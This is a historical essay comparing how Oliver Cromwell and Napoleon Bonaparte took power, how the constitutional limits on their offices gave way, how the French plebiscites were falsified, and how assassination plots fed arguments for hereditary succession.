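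Cromwell replied the next day in the speech where he denied having called himself to power. He listed the officers, the City, the counties and the judges as witnesses, and told the members that they had become witnesses too by accepting election under his writs. *Quotes by Oliver Cromwell* dates "Necessity hath no law" to a speech of the same month. He also conceded that a pretended necessity was the worst kind of fraud. Whether the necessity was real is the right test, but he was asking to judge that himself. Soldiers kept members out of the House until they signed a promise to accept government by a single person and Parliament.

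The members who signed still would not recognise the army's constitution. Worden, in *Oliver Cromwell and Parliament*, finds that they treated the months since December 1653 as a military usurpation. Yet they were willing to make Cromwell Protector themselves, under their own constitution and with powers they chose. This was the nearest he had come to a real invitation from an elected body. The members could set conditions because they were able to withhold the invitation. Cromwell dissolved the parliament in January 1655.

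The Parliament of 1657 made Cromwell an offer he could accept, after his council had kept out many of its elected members. When he dissolved that Parliament the following year, he reminded its members of the offer. In the version in *The Diary of Thomas Burton*, he says, "You advised me to come into this place."

### France's new Cromwells

French politicians had been watching for a Cromwell of their own since the early days of their revolution. D'Onofrio (2022), in *A lifelong and hereditary power*, repeats the historian Roger Barny's list of the men whom contemporaries called "new Cromwells": La Fayette, who commanded the Paris National Guard; Bailly, the city's mayor; the orator Mirabeau; the novelist Laclos; Danton; Robespierre; and, in the end, Bonaparte. Danton took the charge seriously enough to answer it. According to Barny, the French of that decade saw Cromwell as a demagogue cut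 off from the voters and the worst of political criminals.

Some of the French revolutionaries knew seventeenth-century English history well. A few months after Mirabeau died in 1791, a French translation of Catherine Macaulay's history of the period appeared in Paris with a long preface by him. *Histoire républicaine et conscience révolutionnaire* argues that the memory of England's civil war helped to form the revolutionaries' case against absolute monarchy.

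Knowing about Cromwell gave the deputies little protection. When they heard Bonaparte called a Cromwell in 1799, they had already heard the same charge against half a dozen other men, none of whom had seized power with an army. Most of those men had no army to use against the assemblies. La Fayette tried to turn his troops on Paris in August 1792, but they would not follow him.

### Sieyès looks for a general

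Sieyès joined the Directory in the spring of 1799 intending to replace the constitution under which he had been elected. The lawful procedure for amending it took nine years, so he looked for a general. His first choice, Barthélemy Joubert, died in battle in Italy on 15 August. Jean Moreau, another candidate, was reluctant. According to a later story, Moreau told Sieyès, "There is your man," when news reached them that Napoleon had returned from Egypt.

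Sieyès and Napoleon disliked each other, and by November Sieyès needed Napoleon more than Napoleon needed him. Barras had hinted at a plan of his own, and some of the Jacobins, the democratic left, had also approached the general. Napoleon boasted in his proclamation that all the parties had asked for his support, which was nearly true. If Sieyès had withdrawn his invitation, Napoleon might have accepted someone else's.

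The Republic was in serious danger that summer. Austrian and Russian armies had taken most of Italy, a British and Russian force had landed in Holland, and royalists had risen near Toulouse. Most of this danger had passed before the coup. The French beat the Russians at Zurich in late September, and in October the British agreed to leave Holland. Royalist rebels were active again in the west, but the conspirators justified the coup by warning of a Jacobin plot to bring back the Terror. No good evidence of such a plot has ever been found. The Jacobins had a substantial following in the Five Hundred, but they were losing ground. The government had closed their Paris club in August, and in September the chamber rejected, by 245 votes to 171, a motion by the Jacobin general Jourdan to declare the country in danger.

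### The move to Saint-Cloud

The constitution allowed the Council of Ancients to move both chambers out of Paris, and the Five Hundred had no right to object. Its drafters had included this rule to protect the deputies from Paris crowds. The conspirators used it to get the deputies away from the city and surround them with troops.

The Ancients met early on 9 November. The officials who sent out the notices were in on the plan and had left out members likely to object. The rest heard an alarming speech about conspirators and daggers that named no one, then voted to move the chambers the next day to the palace of Saint-Cloud, just west of Paris. They also put Napoleon in command of the troops in and around Paris, to carry out the move and keep the legislature safe. The constitution allowed the Ancients to order the move, but it gave the power to appoint commanders to the Directory.

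The Ancients' request to Napoleon came closer to a real invitation than any other that either general received. The Ancients held a constitutional office, many of them wanted a stronger government, and they could probably have voted no. But they acted on an alleged threat that they had no chance to investigate, and many of the members who might have questioned it were still at home.

By evening the Directory had stopped functioning. Sieyès and his ally Roger Ducos resigned, Barras was talked into resigning too, and Moreau kept the other two directors under guard in their palace.

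### 19 Brumaire

The halls at Saint-Cloud were not ready on 10 November, so the deputies waited in the gardens for several hours and grew suspicious. Someone handed them a printed dialogue between a member of the Ancients and a member of the Five Hundred. D'Onofrio thinks that Napoleon or his close collaborator Pierre-Louis Roederer may have written it. The member of the Ancients quotes Napoleon as calling Caesar and Cromwell bad, worn-out roles, unworthy of a man of sense. Only a madman, he adds, would throw away the Republic's wager against the kings of Europe. An honest general would have had the same reasons as an ambitious one to circulate this, so the deputies could learn little from it about Napoleon's intentions. It does show that his side expected them to be thinking about Cromwell.

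When the sittings opened, the deputies of the Five Hundred swore one after another to uphold the constitution, and some of the Ancients asked for details of the plot. Napoleon lost patience and went in to address the Ancients. He complained that people were already talking of Caesar and Cromwell. Members asked him to name the conspirators, and he gave rambling answers. When one member brought up the constitution, Napoleon replied that they had broken it themselves, in September 1797 and twice since. This was true, although he had sent a general to help them break it in 1797.

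He then walked into the Five Hundred with a few grenadiers. Deputies crowded round him, pushing and shouting that he should be outlawed, and the soldiers had to pull him out. An outlaw could go to the guillotine without a trial, as Robespierre had.

Lucien Bonaparte, president of the Five Hundred, saved the coup. He broke up the sitting when the deputies were about to vote on outlawing his brother Napoleon. Outside, he got on a horse and told the legislature's own guards that a few deputies with daggers were terrorising the rest. He asked them to free the majority, pointed a sword at Napoleon's chest and swore to kill him if he ever attacked the liberty of the French. The guards had hesitated to act for a general, but they obeyed the president of the chamber they were there to protect. They marched in behind drums, and the deputies fled, some through the windows. The daggers were probably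 an invention, but in his proclamation that night Napoleon claimed that twenty assassins had rushed at him.

In the evening Lucien gathered as many cooperative members of the Five Hundred as he could find. Estimates of their number vary, but they were a small minority of the chamber. They abolished the Directory, expelled 61 of their colleagues and made Napoleon, Sieyès and Ducos provisional consuls, and the Ancients agreed. These deputies were free to stay away, but with several thousand soldiers outside and their opponents gone, they could hardly have changed the result.

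Both chambers were to meet again on 20 February 1800, after two committees had revised the constitution. This was a **hand-back clause**, a rule fixing when or how a guardian must give up its powers. But the new constitution came into force in December, and the old chambers never met again.

The deputies had looked after themselves in their decree, which let them keep their salaries during the adjournment and take government posts. Many went on to seats in the new assemblies. Sieyès had expected to write the constitution and had designed a grand but nearly powerless office for the head of state, which Napoleon refused with contempt. Sieyès instead became president of the Senate and received a country estate as a reward from the nation. Lambert stayed in power longer than Sieyès, keeping his commands and his place on the council until he refused to swear loyalty to Cromwell under the new constitution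 of 1657.

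## The limits on the new offices and how they gave way

Men who had just helped a general into power wrote the Instrument of Government, and others who had done the same wrote the Constitution of the Year VIII (the French constitution of December 1799, dated by the revolutionary calendar), but each text set limits on that general. The Instrument drew on two sets of proposals that the New Model Army had prepared for Parliament in 1647 and 1649, but its makers never submitted the Instrument itself to Parliament. Worden (2013), in *Oliver Cromwell and the Instrument of government*, stresses that they issued it as a decree. They imposed it on Scotland and Ireland as well as England. The French government held a popular vote on its constitution but put it into effect on 25 December 1799, six weeks before announcing the result.

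### What the Instrument held back from Cromwell

In Fordham University's text of the Instrument, Cromwell needed the agreement of a majority of the council to make war or peace. The Instrument named the first fifteen councillors, and Cromwell and a majority of the council could add others until the first Parliament met. After that, Parliament would nominate six people for each vacant seat, the council would choose two of them, and Cromwell would pick one of the two. A panel made up mostly of members of Parliament and councillors would try any councillor accused of corruption, and Cromwell could not pardon a guilty one. These rules would have made it hard for him to pack the council, but nobody outside the group that had made him Protector had any say over the first fifteen councillors.

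Parliament had less power over the army than it seemed to. Article 6 barred new taxes without its agreement, but Article 27 set up a permanent revenue for 10,000 horse and dragoons, 20,000 foot and a navy, plus £200,000 a year for the other costs of government. Cromwell and the council would decide how to raise this money, and Parliament could not reduce it without the Protector's agreement. Earlier parliaments had put pressure on kings by refusing them money, but Article 27 allowed a Protector to keep 30,000 soldiers even if Parliament opposed him.

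Cromwell's veto was weak by comparison. If he did not approve a bill within twenty days or persuade Parliament to drop it, Parliament could declare it law without him, unless the bill contradicted the Instrument. The Instrument does not specify who would decide whether a bill contradicted it, and it has no procedure for amendment.

The drafters took the most care to ensure that parliaments met regularly. The first was to meet on 3 September 1654. If Cromwell did not order elections for this or any later regular parliament by a fixed date, the keepers of the Great Seal, which authenticated official documents, had to order them within seven days. If the keepers failed to do so, the sheriffs had to hold the elections on their own authority. Keepers or sheriffs who neglected these duties were guilty of high treason. Once a regular parliament had met, no one could dissolve it for five months without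 its consent.

Article 21 weakened all of this. For the first three parliaments, the council would examine the election returns and admit only the members it judged qualified. The qualifications included being "of known integrity, fearing God, and of good conversation", which let the council reject almost anyone.

At least thirteen councillors had to be present to choose the next Protector, and each had sworn to act impartially. They could elect anyone except a member of the late king's family, so any of Cromwell's sons was eligible.

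### What the Constitution of the Year VIII held back from Napoleon

Only the Senate could renew Napoleon's ten-year term. Under the text UNJF reproduces, a First Consul who left office automatically became a senator, and a senator could never hold any other public post. The drafters had come close to providing for him to hand back power, but they made doing so unattractive. If he had left when his term ended in December 1809, Napoleon would have been forty, the minimum age for a senator, and his career would have been over. The second and third consuls, who could only advise him, were the lawyer Jean-Jacques-Régis de Cambacérès and the former deputy Charles-François Lebrun.

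The two chambers could neither propose nor amend laws. The government could withdraw a bill at any stage and bring it back in a different form. After debating a bill, the Tribunate voted for or against it and sent three speakers to defend its view before the Legislative Body. The chambers had more power over money than their English counterparts, at least on paper, because the government could raise and spend revenue only under an annual law. A declaration of war also required a law, but the government alone directed the army.

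According to *Une constitution trop « vivante »* (Velley, 2019), the Senate, not the voters, was to choose the members of these chambers from a national list of about 6,000 names. To produce the list, about six million citizens would choose a tenth of their number as fit for local office, those men would choose a tenth of themselves, and so on until about 6,000 remained. The first lists were not due until the second year of the new regime, so the first tribunes and legislators took their seats without any vote.

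Much therefore depended on the Senate. Its designers wanted senators with nothing to fear or hope for, so they gave them seats for life and barred them from other offices. Senators were to fill vacancies themselves, choosing among candidates proposed by the First Consul and the two chambers. Velley finds the flaw in the first appointments. Sieyès, Ducos, Cambacérès and Lebrun chose a majority of the first sixty senators, and that majority chose the rest. The Senate also could not uphold or annul a measure unless the Tribunate or the government referred it.

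The philosopher Pierre Cabanis, a supporter of the coup, wrote at the time that an alliance between the executive and the Senate would be the most dangerous of all to public liberty, but he thought such an alliance almost impossible.

The French constitution, like the English one, had no procedure for amendment. Velley gives several reasons. The constitutions of 1791 and 1795 had been so hard to revise that politicians had resorted to force, while an easy procedure might have kept the country in permanent upheaval. Napoleon also did not want to limit his own freedom to act.

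### Parliament's rival constitution

The promise that Cromwell's soldiers made members sign in September 1654 had little basis in the Instrument. Article 12 required the election returns to state that members could not alter government by a single person and Parliament, but no article let Cromwell demand a signature from each member. Dozens of members, including Bradshaw and the republican Sir Arthur Haselrig, refused to sign and stayed out of the House. Those who signed kept to the wording of the promise but began rewriting most of the rest of the Instrument.

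Parliament's draft constitution survives as *The Constitutional Bill of the First Parliament of the Protectorate*. It kept Cromwell's life tenure and the twenty-day veto, but it would have moved several powers from the council to Parliament. Parliament would approve the councillors, who would lose their places forty days after each new Parliament met unless it approved them again. The council could report that an elected member was a Catholic or a royalist, but the House would decide.

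The largest changes concerned the army. The bill guaranteed £400,000 a year for the fleet and the garrisons, which Parliament could not change without the Protector's consent. The field army would get another £700,000 a year, but only until 25 December 1659. After that, Parliament could have refused to renew almost two-thirds of the military budget. When Cromwell died, the army would come under the council until Parliament met and decided what to do with it, so a future Protector would not have inherited command.

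Cromwell had told members in September that shared control of the armed forces was one of four fundamentals he would not give up. He thought a Parliament with sole control would threaten the other three, which were government by a single person and Parliament, a bar on any Parliament making itself permanent, and liberty of conscience. The members had a similar worry about him. On 17 January 1655 they added a clause that made the bill void unless Cromwell accepted every article. On 20 January they added another, declaring that no one ought to raise the militia, the part-time local force, without the consent of the people in Parliament.

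Cromwell dissolved Parliament two days later. The Instrument protected it for five months, which by the calendar ran until 3 February. But the army calculated its pay in months of 28 days, and five of those, or 140 days, had just passed. He seems to have cared about having a legal excuse, though this was a poor one. The rule meant to stop him from dissolving Parliament early had failed over the meaning of "month", and there was no one to appeal to. Parliament had passed no acts, so he never used his veto.

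### The Major-Generals and the money

Cromwell now had to govern without parliamentary taxes. The Instrument had let him and the council make laws by ordinance only until the first Parliament met, and some lawyers doubted that the existing ordinances were valid. George Cony, a London merchant, refused to pay customs duties on that ground. When his three lawyers argued the point in court in May 1655, the government sent them to the Tower. They apologised and dropped the case, and Chief Justice Henry Rolle resigned rather than rule on it. Cromwell could replace judges who embarrassed him.

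A small royalist rising in March 1655 had meanwhile persuaded the government that it needed more security. That autumn Cromwell and the council divided England and Wales into about a dozen districts and put a major-general in charge of each. These officers commanded a new mounted militia of roughly 6,000 men, watched royalists, supervised the local magistrates and were supposed to close disorderly alehouses. To pay for the militia, the government imposed a "decimation", a ten per cent tax on the incomes of the richer royalists. Article 6 plainly forbade this tax, but the council, which should have been the main check on Cromwell between parliaments, helped him impose it.

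The tax did not bring in enough, and England was by then at war with Spain. In the summer of 1656 the major-generals themselves advised calling a Parliament, believing they could manage the elections, but voters returned many critics of the regime. The council used Article 21 to exclude about a hundred members, and another fifty or so stayed away in protest. When the House asked for an explanation, the council replied that it had turned away nobody who met the qualifications. The remaining members voted 125 to 29 to tell their excluded colleagues to apply to the council for approval.

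This purged House still stopped the major-generals. At Christmas, Desborough introduced a bill to continue the decimation tax, and on 29 January 1657 the Commons rejected it by 124 votes to 88. The major-generals could not keep up their militia without the tax, and their rule soon ended. Cromwell made little effort to save it, and several members close to him opposed the bill, so the vote was not a straightforward defeat for him. But he also wanted £400,000 from the same House for the Spanish war, which gave him a good reason to accept its decision.

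### Did the council restrain him?

Historians disagree about how independent the councillors were. Many were soldiers and old friends of Cromwell, and they rarely opposed him in public. Peter Gaunt has argued that they still had real power over policy, and some decisions support this. In late 1655 Cromwell wanted to readmit Jews to England, from which Edward I had expelled them in 1290, but he could not get the council's formal agreement. He settled for tolerating a small community in London without a public declaration. But in 1654 he had sent an expedition to the Spanish West Indies over Lambert's objections.

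Cromwell complained of having too little control. According to a report of a meeting in February 1657, he told about a hundred officers that they had made him their drudge, and blamed them for the Major-Generals and the exclusion of members from Parliament. The complaint was partly self-serving, because he had approved of the Major-Generals and could have objected to the exclusions. Still, the councillors who commanded regiments had some military force behind them, which the other checks on him, civilian and legal, lacked.

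Its limits became clear that summer, when Lambert refused the new oath. Cromwell demanded his military commissions, and Lambert handed them over. His soldiers did nothing, because they were part of the same army and Cromwell was still its commander.

### How the Senate became a way round the chambers

Napoleon began to bypass the legislative chambers within about a year of taking office. On 24 December 1800 a bomb meant for him exploded in the rue Saint-Nicaise in Paris. It soon emerged that royalists had planted it, but he used the attack to move against the Jacobins. His government decided to deport about a hundred of them without trial. A law authorising the deportations would have had to go through the chambers. Article 46 of the constitution let the government detain suspected conspirators on its own authority, but it had to release them or put them on trial within ten days.

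Napoleon proposed using the Senate, and Cambacérès worked out how. The consuls issued the deportation order as a decree on 4 January 1801, and the next day the Senate declared it constitutional in the first senatus-consulte. The senators reasoned that the constitution was silent on the matter and that, because the people had entrusted them with preserving it, they could speak for the people in such cases. Velley argues that Article 46 in fact covered exactly this case. But only the Senate could annul a decree as unconstitutional, and it had just approved this one, so the Jacobins had no further appeal.

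Napoleon also used the Senate to remove critics from the chambers. The Tribunate had resisted the first parts of his new civil code, and many deputies disliked the Concordat, his agreement with the Pope. In January 1802 he withdrew his bills, which left the chambers with nothing to do. One-fifth of each chamber was due for replacement that year, and the constitution had no rule for choosing who would leave. Napoleon thought of using troops, as the Directory had done, but Cambacérès again suggested using the Senate. On 13 March the Senate declared that it would fill the gap, and it then named the members who could stay. The 20 tribunes and 60 legislators it left out included most of the leading critics, among them the writer Benjamin Constant.

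The English council had excluded a larger share of its Parliament in 1656, but it had to turn away elected members. The French Senate had chosen these deputies itself, so it could remove them quietly.

In April 1802 the Senate set aside an explicit constitutional ban. Under Article 93, the nation would "in no case" allow the return of the émigrés, people who had fled the Revolution, beyond the exceptions already in law, and no new exceptions could be made. The Senate offered most of them an amnesty on the grounds that it fit the spirit of the constitution. The amnesty was probably good policy, but Velley objects that the Senate was now making laws, when it had the power only to uphold or annul them.

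By one count that Velley cites, the Senate passed 107 senatus-consultes in all, on subjects ranging from conscription to the organisation of a Paris theatre.

### From ten years to life

In March 1802 France made peace with Britain, and in May the Tribunate proposed that the nation show Napoleon its gratitude. He wanted office for life but would not say so. The Senate accepted his modesty as sincere, or pretended to, and re-elected him in advance for a second ten-year term.

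Napoleon was furious. Cambacérès again found a solution, this time by going to the voters. He told the Council of State, which drafted the government's laws, that the constitution had restricted the Senate's choice and the government should therefore ask the nation. The consuls then ordered a plebiscite on whether Napoleon should be consul for life, a question the Senate had not asked. The constitution provided for a popular vote only on whether to accept the constitution itself.

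On 4 August 1802, two days after proclaiming the result, the Senate passed the 86 articles known as the Constitution of the Year X. Napoleon gained the right to present his own successor to the Senate. He could ratify treaties of peace and alliance without a law, and his government could summon or suspend the Legislative Body whenever it liked. The Tribunate was to shrink from 100 members to 50. The Senate could dissolve the Tribunate or the Legislative Body. It could also interpret the constitution and settle anything the text did not cover, but only when the government proposed it.

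Velley points out that the Senate adopted these articles by a procedure that the articles themselves created. The plebiscite could not justify them, because voters had answered a single question about Napoleon's tenure, and most of the articles dealt with other things.

The new text also reversed the principle behind the Senate's design. Napoleon would now propose the candidates for vacant seats and could appoint some senators directly, and senators could become ministers. He also created "senatorships", which came with land and a manor house, according to Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Senate*. Napoleon still could not dismiss senators, but he could now offer them substantial rewards.

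When Napoleon became emperor in 1804, he used the Senate's procedure again. He abolished the Tribunate in 1807.

### The three plebiscites

The official totals were:

| Plebiscite | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | The Constitution of the Year VIII | 3,011,007 | 1,562 |
| 1802 | Should Napoleon be consul for life? | 3,653,600 | 8,374 |
| 1804 | Hereditary succession in the Bonaparte family | 3,572,329 | 2,569 |

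The 1802 figures are from Wikiwand's *1802 French constitutional referendum*. Many histories give a slightly lower yes vote for that year, about 3.57 million.

The 1800 total is false. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois compared the departments' returns with the tables the Ministry of the Interior used to compile the published result, and found about 1.55 million genuine yes votes. Lucien Bonaparte, who had become interior minister after the coup, had his officials add thousands of votes to the totals of individual departments, around 900,000 in all. They added roughly another 550,000 for the army and navy, as though every soldier and sailor had voted yes. If the electorate was about six million, as Velley says, the official result implied that half of it had voted, when the real figure was nearer a quarter.

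The government would have won easily without fraud. It inflated turnout because an honest count would have shown that Napoleon's constitution had attracted fewer votes than the Jacobin constitution of 1793, which had received about 1.8 million.

Langlois's correction also changes the meaning of the 1802 vote. Wikiwand reports that turnout rose by just over eight percentage points from 1800 and that 2.1 million more people voted yes, but the first increase is measured from the official 1800 total and the second from the corrected one. On the corrected figures, the yes vote more than doubled in two years, a much greater success than Napoleon could admit without exposing the earlier fraud.

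Some of this support was genuine. By the summer of 1802 Napoleon had brought peace and reopened the churches. *Napoleon and the Foundation of the Empire* (2010) argues that he could not have replaced the Republic with an empire unless many ordinary people, as well as the political elite, had wanted it. But the support was uneven. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites* shows the least enthusiasm in the west, where royalism was strong, and maps areas where more than 80 per cent of voters stayed away. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Voting in Toulouse, 1793–1815* shows considerable support in that city in 1802, but by 1804 the Empire did no better there than the Jacobin Republic had in 1793.

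Turnout is better evidence of Napoleon's popularity than the tiny share of no votes, because the ballot was not secret. Citizens wrote their names and answers in a public register. An opponent who voted no might reasonably fear a visit from the police, and staying at home was safer.

The voters could not have stopped much either. The constitution of 1799 was already in force when they approved it. In 1804 Napoleon had been emperor for almost six months before the government announced the result, and Velley notes that the question covered only the hereditary succession, not the rest of the 142 articles. The change in 1802 was the only one of the three that took effect after the votes were counted.

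Voting continued in other forms. In *The First European Elections*, Crook (2014) studies the elections that the regime held between 1802 and 1813, even in annexed territories, and considers them significant. But they gave no one a way to remove Napoleon.

### Consent in England

Cromwell never put his office to a popular vote. He sought recognition from parliaments instead. Voters in English county elections had to own property worth £200, and the French electorate was far larger.

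Like the French registers, Cromwell's method made opponents identify themselves, in this case by refusing to sign the promise of September 1654. But the members who signed then sat together in the House for months, with the power to debate and to vote on money, and they used that time to write a rival constitution. The purged Parliament of 1656 voted down the decimation tax and then drafted its own constitution, the Humble Petition and Advice.

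A French citizen's role in a plebiscite ended when he signed the register. He could not attach conditions to his answer or change it later, and he had no colleagues to bargain with. This made a plebiscite much safer for a ruler than even a purged parliament.

### Who could enforce the limits

Several of the limits on both men worked only if the men chose to observe them. No one could make Cromwell keep a Parliament sitting for five calendar months. The treason penalties for officials who failed to call elections added little protection, since a Protector who did not want a Parliament was unlikely to prosecute them. In France, only the Senate could defend the ten-year term, and it had offered to extend the term before Napoleon openly asked.

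Money was a more effective limit in England. Article 27 of the Instrument guaranteed Cromwell enough revenue for 30,000 soldiers, but in 1654 he had more than 50,000, and a war with Spain was about to begin. This shortfall gave Parliament its bargaining power. For twenty months after January 1655, Cromwell managed by cutting the army's pay and numbers and taxing without consent, and the shortage brought him back to Parliament only in September 1656. If the guaranteed revenue had covered the whole army and the war, he might not have called another Parliament until the Instrument required it.

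The French chambers had a stronger claim to control the budget but never used it to stop Napoleon. After March 1802 their members knew the Senate could remove them, and Napoleon could also draw on money from abroad, as he had in Italy. Neither the deputies nor the senators had troops or revenue of their own.

The Senate finally turned against Napoleon in 1814. On 31 March the armies of Russia, Prussia and Austria entered Paris. The next day the senators set up a provisional government, and on 3 April they deposed him by senatus-consulte, the same kind of decree that had made him emperor ten years earlier. The constitution still gave them no right to do this, but his enemies' troops now occupied the city.

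## How assassination plots became an argument for hereditary rule

Once Cromwell and Napoleon were no longer bound by the limits on their offices, their enemies had few ways to remove them except by killing them, and several groups tried. Supporters of both rulers concluded from these attempts that if the country's peace depended on one man, his enemies could end it by killing him, so he should have a successor ready. This is a fair argument for settling the succession, but it does not show that the successor must come from the ruler's own family.

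### The Sindercombe plot

Edward Sexby was one of the New Model Army's agitators in 1647 and later an officer Cromwell trusted. He turned against Cromwell after the expulsion of the Rump and joined the Levellers, a radical movement that wanted a much wider vote. In 1655 he offered their help to Spain. According to Lingard's *The History of England*, the Spanish court gave him 40,000 crowns and promised 6,000 soldiers once his party held an English port. Sexby was also willing to work with the royalists but advised them not to mention the king until Cromwell was gone.

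Sexby chose Miles Sindercombe, a former quartermaster whom General Monck had dismissed from the army in Scotland, to do the killing. He left him £1,600, according to Carlyle's *Oliver Cromwell's Letters and Speeches*. The government's narrative, reprinted in British History Online's *A brief Relation of the late Dangerous Plot*, describes what Sindercombe did with it. He and an accomplice named Cecil rented a house in Hammersmith with a room overlooking the road to Hampton Court, at a narrow, dirty spot where coaches had to slow down. They planned to fire a device from the room that would tear Cromwell's coach apart. They also filed through the hinges of a gate at Hyde Park so that they could escape, and rode among Cromwell's escort there, but he never strayed far enough from his company for them to attack. They paid one of his life guards, a man named Toope, £10 and promised him £1,500 more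 to tell them when Cromwell was going out and where in the coach he would sit.

On 8 January 1657 the plotters left a basket of incendiary material in the chapel at Whitehall, with two slow matches set to light it at about one in the morning. Guards found it at about nine that evening. Toope informed on the plotters, soldiers arrested Sindercombe and Cecil, and Cecil confessed. A jury convicted Sindercombe on 9 February, but he died in the Tower the night before his execution, probably from poison.

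Cecil was in government custody when he confessed, and so was Sexby when he admitted later that year to having paid for the plot. Better evidence comes from Captain Titus, a royalist agent in Antwerp who had no reason to invent evidence for Cromwell. He wrote about the plot to Edward Hyde, an adviser to the exiled Charles II. In one letter he regretted that an earlier attempt, on the opening day of Parliament, had failed, and added that a major-general had been ready to join in if it succeeded. In another he complained that the fire at Whitehall had needed too much time and too many people.

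The letters, like Sexby's dealings with Spain, also show that the plotters expected Cromwell's death to make a rising or an invasion possible, but did not think it would be enough by itself.

### What Parliament did with the plot

The House of Commons heard the evidence on 19 January and agreed to congratulate Cromwell on his escape. John Ashe, a member from Somerset, also wanted to ask Cromwell to take up the government "according to the ancient constitution", meaning as king. He argued that this would end their enemies' hopes of succeeding by plotting. Luke Robinson objected that the old constitution served Charles Stuart's interest, and said he hoped nobody was calling Charles in again.

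Ashe's argument had a legal basis. An English king's heir succeeded him at the moment of his death, but the office of Protector stood empty until the council elected a successor, and the plotters could hope to use the interval.

The idea of making Cromwell king predated the plot, however. Smith quotes the Swedish ambassador, who wrote in July 1656 that Cromwell would probably become king during the coming Parliament. Members were also considering a rival remedy, a tax for the major-generals' militia. On 21 January, Burton records, the Speaker presented copies of the plotters' examinations, and the House then resumed debating the tax. A reader of those examinations could easily have concluded that Cromwell needed more soldiers. The Commons rejected the tax eight days later, and within a month some members had brought in a proposal for a crown. They seem to have used the plot to support a civilian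 settlement that they already preferred to rule by the major-generals.

The government spread news of the danger widely. It published an account of the conspiracy, and on 2 February Parliament ordered a declaration for a day of thanksgiving, which the sheriffs were to deliver to every parish minister. The newspaper *Mercurius Politicus* printed a report from Edinburgh urging a settlement that would protect Cromwell while he lived and preserve the cause "after him". When members of Parliament came to congratulate him on 23 January, Cromwell himself thanked God and Parliament at some length but did not mention the succession.

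The new constitution, reproduced in British History Online's *The humble Petition and Advice* (1911), repeated the argument. In the preamble, members of Parliament told Cromwell that his enemies held it as "a received Principle" that destroying him while the succession was unsettled would be enough to throw the country into "blood and confusion". The first article therefore asked him to "appoint and Declare" his successor during his lifetime.

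Cromwell's power to name his successor did not make the office hereditary, since he could have chosen one of his generals. It could deter assassins only if he made the name public. If, as Fitzgibbons argues, he never named anybody, he never used the protection that Parliament had given him. He may have had a little protection anyway. Lady Conway, quoted by Sherwood, in *Oliver Cromwell, Kingship and the Humble Petition and Advice*, described the revised office as "absolutely regal and hereditary". She was wrong about the text, but a plotter who shared her impression would have expected Richard to take over.

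In May 1657 a pamphlet called *Killing No Murder* appeared, which Sexby later admitted was his. It argued that killing a tyrant was lawful and honourable, and it accused the Lieutenant of the Tower of having had Sindercombe smothered. Sexby returned to England in disguise and was a prisoner by the end of the summer. Before he died in the Tower in January 1658, he withdrew the accusation in front of a minister and other witnesses, though he was then the Lieutenant's prisoner.

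### The *Parallèle* of November 1800

In France, the argument for an heir appeared in print before the most serious attempt on Napoleon's life. On 1 November 1800, less than a year after he became First Consul, an anonymous sixteen-page pamphlet titled *Parallèle entre César, Cromwel, Monck et Bonaparte* came out in Paris. It was presented as a fragment translated from English.

Pierre-Louis Roederer, who was close to the Bonaparte brothers, wrote that well-informed people attributed most of the text to the poet Louis de Fontanes and the outbursts at the end to Lucien Bonaparte, then minister of the interior. Others suspected the writer Pierre-Louis de Lacretelle, who had praised the Brumaire coup in print. Napoleon was involved too. D'Onofrio recounts that Napoleon told Roederer the idea had been his own, as an answer to English slanders. Lucien said that his brother had approved the text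 in advance, and that he himself still had the original, with four corrections in Napoleon's hand. Roederer had not seen the corrections but was inclined to believe Lucien.

The comparison with Cromwell was the longest, and it was unfair to him. It portrayed him as an ordinary officer, still obscure at forty, who won with troops Fairfax had trained and fought only his own countrymen, whereas Bonaparte had been a hero since his youth and had beaten foreign enemies. Above all, Cromwell had killed his king, while Bonaparte had been too young to share in the crimes of the Revolution. D'Onofrio regards this last contrast as decisive because it separated Napoleon from Robespierre as well as from Cromwell.

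The *Parallèle entre César, Cromwell, Monck et Bonaparte* dealt more briefly with Monck and Caesar. Monck had restored the Stuarts, and some people expected Napoleon to restore the Bourbons, but the *Parallèle* argued that he was too great to take second place to a king. It accepted Caesar as his equal as a soldier, but said that Caesar had led the mob against men of property. It also called Caesar a usurper, whereas Napoleon was a lawful consul approved by three million citizens voting "individually and in secret". Both the number and the claim of secrecy were false, as Lucien, whose ministry had inflated the count, knew very well.

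The last two pages turn to what would happen if Napoleon died. The author writes that the Republic would be happy if he were immortal, but that the fate of thirty million people depended on one life. "Where are his heirs?" the author asks, and where are the institutions that could continue his work? If a cry in the street announced his death, the French could expect the rule of an assembly, with informers, prisons and scaffolds, or a series of generals overthrowing one another. The author mentions only two other possibilities, the Bourbons and "S...", whom every reader took to be Sieyès, and warns that the French were sleeping on the edge of an abyss and were mad to sleep so soundly.

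The pamphlet was sent in envelopes to public officials in Paris and all the departments, and it went through at least three editions in about two weeks. Then the government turned against it. Joseph Fouché, the minister of police, ordered the prefects to stop distributing it and called it the product of an intrigue. Napoleon had Sieyès's initial removed from the second edition and sent his foreign minister to apologise to Sieyès. An officer burned a thousand copies at a military parade.

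Lucien lost his ministry and went to Madrid as ambassador. Napoleon's former secretary Bourrienne published his *Memoirs of Napoleon Bonaparte* decades later, and in one scene Napoleon shouts at Fouché for not imprisoning Lucien. Bourrienne is an unreliable witness, and if Lucien was telling the truth about the corrections, much of this anger was for show.

Napoleon objected to hereditary rule four years before he made it law. According to Roederer, he thought the nation "not yet ripe" for it. He also told Roederer that heredity had never been instituted anywhere but had established itself, and that it was too absurd for people to accept as a law.

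### The bomb in the rue Saint-Nicaise

On 10 October 1800, three weeks before the *Parallèle* appeared, police arrested several republicans at the Opera for planning to stab Bonaparte there. A police informer had encouraged and supplied them, so it is hard to tell how dangerous they would have been on their own.

The next attempt was certainly real. On the evening of 24 December Napoleon set out from the Tuileries palace to hear Haydn's *Creation* at the Opera. Royalists had left a cart carrying a barrel of gunpowder in the rue Saint-Nicaise, and one of them had paid a fourteen-year-old girl to hold the horse. The bomb went off seconds after Napoleon's coach passed. It killed the girl and others in the street, but Napoleon was unhurt and went on to the concert.

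Fouché suspected royalists from the start. His police traced the dead horse to the man who had bought it, and arrested two of the bombers in January. By then Napoleon had used the attack against the Jacobins. He did not use it to ask for an heir, although it supported the argument of the *Parallèle* by showing the public how close the country had come to losing him. Only weeks earlier, he had dismissed Lucien for suggesting that he needed an heir.

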